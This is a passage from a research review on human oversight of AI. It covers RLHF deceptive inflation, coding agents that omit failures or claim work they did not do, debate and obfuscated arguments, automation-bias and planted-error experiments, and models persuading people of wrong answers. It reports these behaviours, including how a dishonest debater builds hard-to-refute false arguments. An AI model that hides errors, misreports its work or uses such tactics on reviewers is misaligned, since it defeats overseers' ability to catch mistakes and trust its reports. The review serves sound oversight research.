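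These mathematical results rest on the simplifying assumptions that there is one rater with fixed values, that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always look the same to her, and that training finds the behaviour that maximises her ratings. Lang and colleagues expect real raters, who are less consistent, to cause problems at least as bad. The assumption most open to challenge is that the rater's beliefs stay the same while the agent changes. If she learned from occasional audits that blank logs usually meant hidden failures, she would rate those logs lower, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average.

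Another remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of what the rater saw and believed. In the long-log example, this is enough to work out what the rater values. It is not enough in the hidden-errors example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no rating can show how she values the two separately. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the corrected method reached the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method also needs an accurate account of each rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real raters.

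Current models sometimes leave failures out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models performed about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

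The problem affects agents from more than one company. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. In the runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file, and a user who read only the report could not have told which kind of run it described.

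Both findings fit the prediction of deceptive inflation, but neither shows that raters' limited view caused the behaviour. An agent might also behave this way because it has lost track of what it has done. Lang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments with raters who had limited time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An argument can mislead reviewers even when they can see every step. Debate, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a proposal for dealing with such arguments. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which of them gave more true and useful information.

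Debate is meant to let an honest debater lead the judge straight to the weak point in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system that writes a large code change and another that criticizes it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by citing a software library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of that library. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

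Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it had meant. To counter this tactic, they designed a method for AI debaters that saves a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which would not have seen the rest of the debate.

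Researchers studying debate found no answer to what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a separate argument, but can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being faulty.

For example, an honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself by using a test that detects this without finding them. A dishonest debater can argue that it has none by picking a number $X$ and claiming that there are no such factors below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could see that only one of the arguments requires a hopeless search. In the physics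 questions, they found no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from the honest ones.

To construct a wrong argument that is hard to refute, a debater starts with the answer he has to defend. He looks for a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that this claim is true and supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion. He doesn't need to know which premises are false, and the argument is hard to attack because he doesn't know.

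Checking a sample of the steps helps little. If an argument has 500 steps, one of which is wrong, a judge who checks 25 at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one flaw or none, finding no errors in those 25 steps should lower her estimate that it is flawed only from 50% to 48.7%. She would have to check 450 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. If the argument had ten flaws, checking 25 steps would find at least one about 40% of the time.

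Sampling works better on 500 separate outputs than on a chain of reasoning, where one error that the reviewer misses can make the conclusion worthless. A missed error in a separate output affects only that output.

A judge who refused to trust any long argument would reject correct ones too. Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest answers to the same kind of physics question and had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the simplest claims for the honest side to win, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Even that would not be enough over 500 steps, because if each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 500 were right would be only 0.7%.

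Experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer that they cannot justify in steps a layperson can check. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. A reviewer who accepts only explicit, fully checkable arguments will reject many correct answers from experts, and perhaps from capable AI systems as well.

### What theory can guarantee about debate

The early mathematical results on debate were very encouraging because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. According to Barnes and Christiano, the original proposal included a proof that a judge who can perform only short computations can referee correct answers to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps. Barnes and Christiano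 added cross-examination and extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are astronomically long.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have realistic limits, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for an efficient checker, which may use random choices, to verify. But the debaters could write out a proof that short in full for a checker to read, instead of debating.

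Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works within this restriction. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. In the code example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. This avoids obfuscation but gives up the main advantage of debate, that nobody had to produce the whole argument.

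Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, which keeps the shortcut but changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and divides her argument for it into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points in each round for correctly predicting the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent, and in the final round for predicting how the human judgement will differ from his estimate. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong.

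Suppose Alice offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and insists that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 points four times out of five, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.8 points otherwise, so on average she gains nothing. Ordinary recursive debate would require Bob to point to the false subclaim, and he would usually pick the wrong one. By giving probabilities, he can admit that he doesn't know, which is enough to stop Alice from exploiting the confusion.

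An honest Alice does better because she knows which subclaims are true. If Bob stubbornly gives true subclaims low probabilities, she can pursue his error through successive rounds until he contradicts himself or a human judges against him. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so she gains more than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can earn a definite positive reward against any estimator, provided she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Second, for every prover there is an estimator who, using not much more computation than she does, limits her average reward to an amount proportional to how often her answers are right, plus a small margin. This limit applies to dishonest provers even if their arguments are unstable.

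Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing, for some modest number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority view changes only if a quarter of the favourable studies turn out to be wrong, which gives $\rho = 4$. For a 500-step chain in which any error is fatal, $\rho$ is 500. If each study or step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the drug verdict has at most a 0.4% chance of changing, while the chain could have a 50% chance of failing.

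Prover-estimator debate therefore guards against accepting wrong arguments by allowing more correct ones to be rejected. A correct argument loses if it depends on every one of many uncertain steps and the prover can't find a more robust version. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

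The bound on Bob's computation depends heavily on how Alice divides her argument. It contains the factor $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round, so going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 65,000. Stability reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Bob picked subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, he would need about $q^d$ debates to catch a flaw $d$ rounds deep, or 3,125 debates for five rounds of five subclaims. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates for a useful training signal, which is about 32 for five rounds if $\rho$ is 2.

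Whether AI systems would learn to debate this way is an open question. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires the true answers. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions. It gives the debaters a reason to answer correctly in training, but the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate.

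The theorem's history also shows how easily a flaw can go unnoticed in a careful argument. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. The last three of the paper's six authors found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

Even the corrected theorem assumes that the human judgement at the end of each debate is correct. Two systems could follow the protocol perfectly and still reach a wrong answer if people consistently misjudge the simple questions they are asked at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave these systematic errors to future work, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in the subclaims they choose.

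## Experiments with planted errors: how often reviewers catch them

Debate requires people to judge simple questions. Researchers can test how well people do this by planting errors in automated output and counting how many the reviewers catch. The simplest experiments use errors that nobody argues for, such as a false alarm, a wrong label or a dangerous command.

### Omission and commission errors in the cockpit

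Much of the early work was in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that helped define the problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

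Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka calls missing a problem because the aid didn't detect it an omission error. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them were correct. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one resisted all six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

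Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more events where the aid was right, but to about 2 fewer where it gave no alert and about 4 fewer where its instruction was wrong. The aid is therefore worth using if all events matter equally, but not if those six or so additional errors include one during an engine fire.

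The participants were undergraduates with ten minutes of full practice, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

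Another experiment in Skitka's report tested whether a second person would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with the same kind of aid and again six opportunities for each type of error. Neither having a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a measurable difference to either type. Students whose training taught them about omission and commission errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to monitor.

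In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this literature and explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. On this account, monitoring is especially hard when a system has worked flawlessly so far, because the reviewer has to keep looking for a failure she has never seen.

### Why people miss rare errors

The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12% of events. Many systems fail less often, and rare errors are harder to catch even without automated advice.

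*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that simulated a baggage check. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Other researchers found similar results when people searched for a letter T among Ls. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

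Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* covers a much wider range of rarity, in a game whose players look for illegal items. Thirty of the 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Rare and common items may also have differed in how hard they were to see, so this comparison isolates the effect of frequency less well than a laboratory experiment that changes only frequency.

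Part of the effect may be a sensible adjustment that goes wrong when misses are costly. A reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible should lean further towards acceptance as errors become rarer. If $p$ is the base rate of errors, signal detection theory gives her best criterion as

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity, $d'$, is 1.53. If half of all outputs are wrong, her best criterion, $c^*$, is zero and she catches 78% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, $c^*$ is about 3 and she catches about 1% of the errors, but she still makes the right decision 99% of the time. The formula for $c^*$ treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If a missed error were 99 times as bad, her best criterion would be zero again, and she should still catch 78% of the errors.

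Real searchers don't shift their criterion nearly that far, but one attempt to help them suggests that they do shift it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of trials in which targets were common, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets. The bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there, as expected if they had become more suspicious but no better at telling the cases apart.

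Inattention is another possible explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. However, they did not induce the mind wandering, so boredom or tiredness could have contributed to both the wandering and the misses. People may also press the "no target" button too quickly out of habit, in which case letting them undo their last answer would help.

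These experiments involve a target that people can recognise, such as a weapon or a letter. A reviewer of AI output often doesn't know what the error will look like. The output also comes with an implicit assurance that it is fine, whereas a baggage screener has no such assurance about a bag.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

People who approve a coding agent's actions have to watch for rare errors while answering one prompt after another. Anthropic tested this in an August 2026 study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

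The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but the published account doesn't say whether the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous command was random. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The result also doesn't separate fatigue from the rarity of dangerous commands, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row has more reason to expect another.

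Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were weakest where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Catalini and colleagues' warning about two AI checkers missing the same errors therefore also applies, to some extent, to a person and a machine.

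Anthropic gives no false-rejection rate for this experiment, either for the testers or for the check. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work, their $d'$ would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some degree but were strongly biased towards approval. If they refused 10% of harmless commands, $d'$ would be about 0.2 and their refusals would be little better than random. A check that blocked many harmless commands could also reach 89% without distinguishing them well from dangerous ones.

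Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so the result should be replicated independently, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a small bias in the method to explain. A more serious limitation is that the testers worked in an environment someone else had built for a test, where approving a command that deletes files may be reasonable. Developers with their own work at risk might look harder, but they might also be in more of a hurry. The study shows that most of these testers approved a clearly dangerous command under these conditions, but it doesn't establish how often professional developers in general would catch one.

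### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical trials test people who are trained to recognise errors and usually have the evidence to do so. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

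| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that measured only those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time on those cases. The suggestions came from the experimenters, who presented them as the output of a new AI product, so the results show how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. No group read the same images without suggestions, so the study cannot show how much of the gap in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions comes from wrong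 advice making readers worse, and how much from correct advice making them better.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated diagnosis study, this one with an unaided baseline. Correct AI support made the 223 healthcare professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect support brought their accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in the use of AI would protect doctors from its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. Half of them received recommendations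 without errors. For the other half, the experimenters planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points.

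Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The trial does not rule this out, because both groups received advice under ChatGPT's name. Isolating automation bias would have required a group that received the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the doctors with faulty recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

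The objection is a sound criticism of the label "automation bias", but a hospital relying on these doctors to catch errors would have the same problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors about AI's mistakes might help if they defer to AI because they think machines are especially accurate, but it wouldn't address the problem if the same errors in a textbook would mislead them just as much.

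Skitka's omission errors are harder to explain in this way, since the aid gave no information about the events that students missed. But a student who relied on alerts could take the absence of one to mean that nothing had happened. A usually reliable human colleague who failed to raise the alarm might have had the same effect.

### A system that gets steadily worse

Doctors might notice that a system is failing by seeing many of its outputs, even if they cannot be sure about any single one. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians (who practise under supervision) and 11 were experienced physicians.

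Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but made its recommendations correct 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of the time in successive blocks. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Participants could replay every recording as often as they liked.

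Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording themselves first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. This second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, and it let the researchers measure how well people did unaided.

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block, while the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants changed more correct recommendations to wrong answers than wrong ones to correct answers. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than the unaided answers. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' 58% accuracy was also the share of errors they caught, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

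Cognitive forcing did not help overall. In the last block, people who judged the recordings before seeing the machine's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With ten recordings and 24 people per group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. It is better evidence that committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people. Unaided accuracy did not decline significantly across the blocks, so many participants must have started with a correct answer and changed it to match the machine's wrong one.

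A loss of self-confidence may explain this. In the cognitive-forcing group, people became less confident in their initial answers from block to block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence dropped before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when participants disagreed with a system they believed to be 96% accurate, they doubted themselves instead of the system. That would have been reasonable if the system had still been that accurate. When someone who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an independent adviser who is right 96% of the time, the odds favour the adviser by 8 to 1.

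The participants kept using the 96% figure after it had stopped being true. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. Nobody told participants the correct answers along the way, so their only sign of the decline was that they disagreed with the system more often.

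A real malfunction might be easier or harder to detect. It could come and go, or affect only some patients. Doctors at work would have other information about the patient, but also less time. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures also make the last block harder to interpret, although people's unaided answers stayed about as accurate with the same pictures.

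### What people learn from the errors they see

People do rely less on a system when they can see that it has failed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

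Participants sensibly bid less when the tool had performed worse in the demonstration, but the adjustment was small. Someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep performing as it had in the demonstration would value the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents in the three conditions. Between the best and worst conditions, that value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. However, participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they may have expected some of their own attempts to fail in every condition.

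Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones. The difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. If that holds more widely, a reviewer who sees an AI system fail at something simple may not become much more careful with its harder work. But the experiment measured whether people chose to use a tool, while reviewers usually have to judge output they already have.

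Learning from errors is harder when the AI's output also influences what the reviewer sees. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports on two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI system incorrectly labelled patients with a fictitious disease as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the other, the treatment had no effect, but doctors made the same mistake. An earlier study by the team found similar results with laypeople.

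Viñas attributes this partly to a causal illusion, in which people believe that one event causes another when it doesn't. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without a treatment, and a doctor gives it to 80 of 100 patients labelled highly sensitive to it but only 20 of 100 others. She will see 48 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients within each group, which are all 60%. A reviewer who acts on a system's output can therefore gain plenty of experience with the system without ever testing whether its output is correct.

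### Attention, trust, workload and rarity

All four explanations have some support, and comparing the experiments shows where each falls short.

Inattention explains Skitka's omission errors well. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events, so the events were not too hard to see. Inattention explains much less about the heart-sounds trial. People in the cognitive-forcing group paid attention to each recording and gave an answer before the AI could influence them, but then gave up correct answers.

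Trust explains that result better, but people's reported trust is a poor guide to what they do. Skitka's students thought the aid gave a correct instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who estimated more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, while those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more. These correlations come from a questionnaire that students completed afterwards, when some may have been trying to make sense of their own behaviour.

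Reviewers can miss errors even when they are not overworked. Schlicker and colleagues let people replay recordings without a time limit, and Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Workload alone cannot explain Skitka's results either, because students without the aid had the same steering task and found the experiment no more difficult. None of these experiments varied workload by itself, so they do not show how much a heavier load would worsen error detection. The effort of checking does seem to matter, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

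The search for a T among Ls shows that rarity alone can cause misses, since no machine advises the searchers. But people also accept wrong advice when errors are common. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the last block of heart sounds, all of them were. Frequent errors let an experiment collect more data from each participant, but they also give participants more chances to become suspicious. If a system is wrong once in a thousand outputs, reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than these trials suggest.

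## Experiments on people judging persuasive but wrong AI arguments

In most of the experiments with planted errors, the errors came without supporting arguments. But language models usually give reasons for their answers. To test how those reasons affect reviewers, researchers have told models to argue for false answers. They have also trained models to win approval and measured whether people then accept more of their mistakes.

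### An AI and paid people argue for wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

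| Quiz takers | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, so Claude's wrong arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as wrong arguments from people did. Claude's right arguments also helped more than people's did. If quiz takers responded the same way whatever the mix of right and wrong arguments, talking to Claude would improve their overall accuracy as long as it argued for the right answer on more than about 55% of questions.

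Like a reviewer, a quiz taker with a persuader has to accept or reject an answer that someone else proposes. When Claude was the persuader, people ended up with its proposed answer 82.4% of the time when that answer was right and 44.9% when it was wrong. Someone who ignored Claude and did as well as the solo group would have chosen the same answer 70.2% and 29.8% of the time. Both pairs of figures give a sensitivity, $d'$, of about 1.06, so the arguments made people more likely to agree with Claude but no better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper's separate compliance rates, 88.6% and 45.7%, give a $d'$ of about 1.3, so the arguments may have slightly helped people tell the two apart.

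To find out why Claude was more persuasive, Liu and colleagues compared the chats. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used harder vocabulary. When the researchers considered several features of the text together, only words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage, at about 1.4 of roughly 8 points. Hedges such as "maybe" made no measurable difference. These findings are correlational, because nobody varied the wording while keeping the argument the same. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used words of certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, though its wrong arguments still lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%.

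With each question in the quiz, people followed Claude's wrong arguments about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their tendency to follow its correct arguments did not measurably decline. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterward, they followed Claude on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. People can evidently learn to discount an adviser if they know enough to notice when it is wrong.

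### Whether people notice that an adviser is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose questions that people would rarely know enough to answer. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right for about half of the students.

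In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had been right all four times before, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong all four times. The 61% overstates the model's influence, because the researchers had picked the question on which each student was least confident and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The model persuaded students about as often when it defended false answers (82%) as when it defended true ones (76%).

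Students learned to distrust a model that was always wrong only when they got feedback. Across the experiments, students given feedback on the right answers followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Students without feedback followed them 38% and 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Participants in the heart-sounds trial also had no feedback, and most didn't notice the system getting worse.

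True answers had an advantage only when students were already very confident in their own view. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. Students who received feedback could tell afterwards that the always-wrong model had often been wrong, but not whether it had made mistakes or been instructed to mislead them. A reviewer would want to know which, because a model that was only mistaken may be reliable on other questions.

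These conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and students weren't allowed to consult anything else. A reviewer with a search engine might do much better. But people rarely get feedback at work as prompt and clear as these students did. Someone who follows wrong advice about a contract may not learn of the mistake for years.

### Persuasive arguments with more claims to check

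Researchers can't mark political opinions right or wrong, but they can often check the facts that people cite for them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

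Talking with a model changed people's opinions about 40% to 50% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Of eight persuasion strategies, offering facts and evidence was the most effective. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of checkable claims in models' arguments accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models. Specialised training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods worked, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

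This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many facts may get more of them wrong. Either way, an argument with many claims takes a reviewer longer to check, so this kind of persuasion creates a volume problem even within a single answer.

In one training method, which resembles RLHF, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. For open-source models, this increased the average shift from 7.3 points on a 100-point scale to about 9.6. The researchers were trying to make the models persuasive. For developers who use RLHF to get good answers, the more important question is whether ordinary training has a similar effect by accident.

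### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. APPS is a collection of programming problems. The model had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

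The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments in a similar task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For APPS, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

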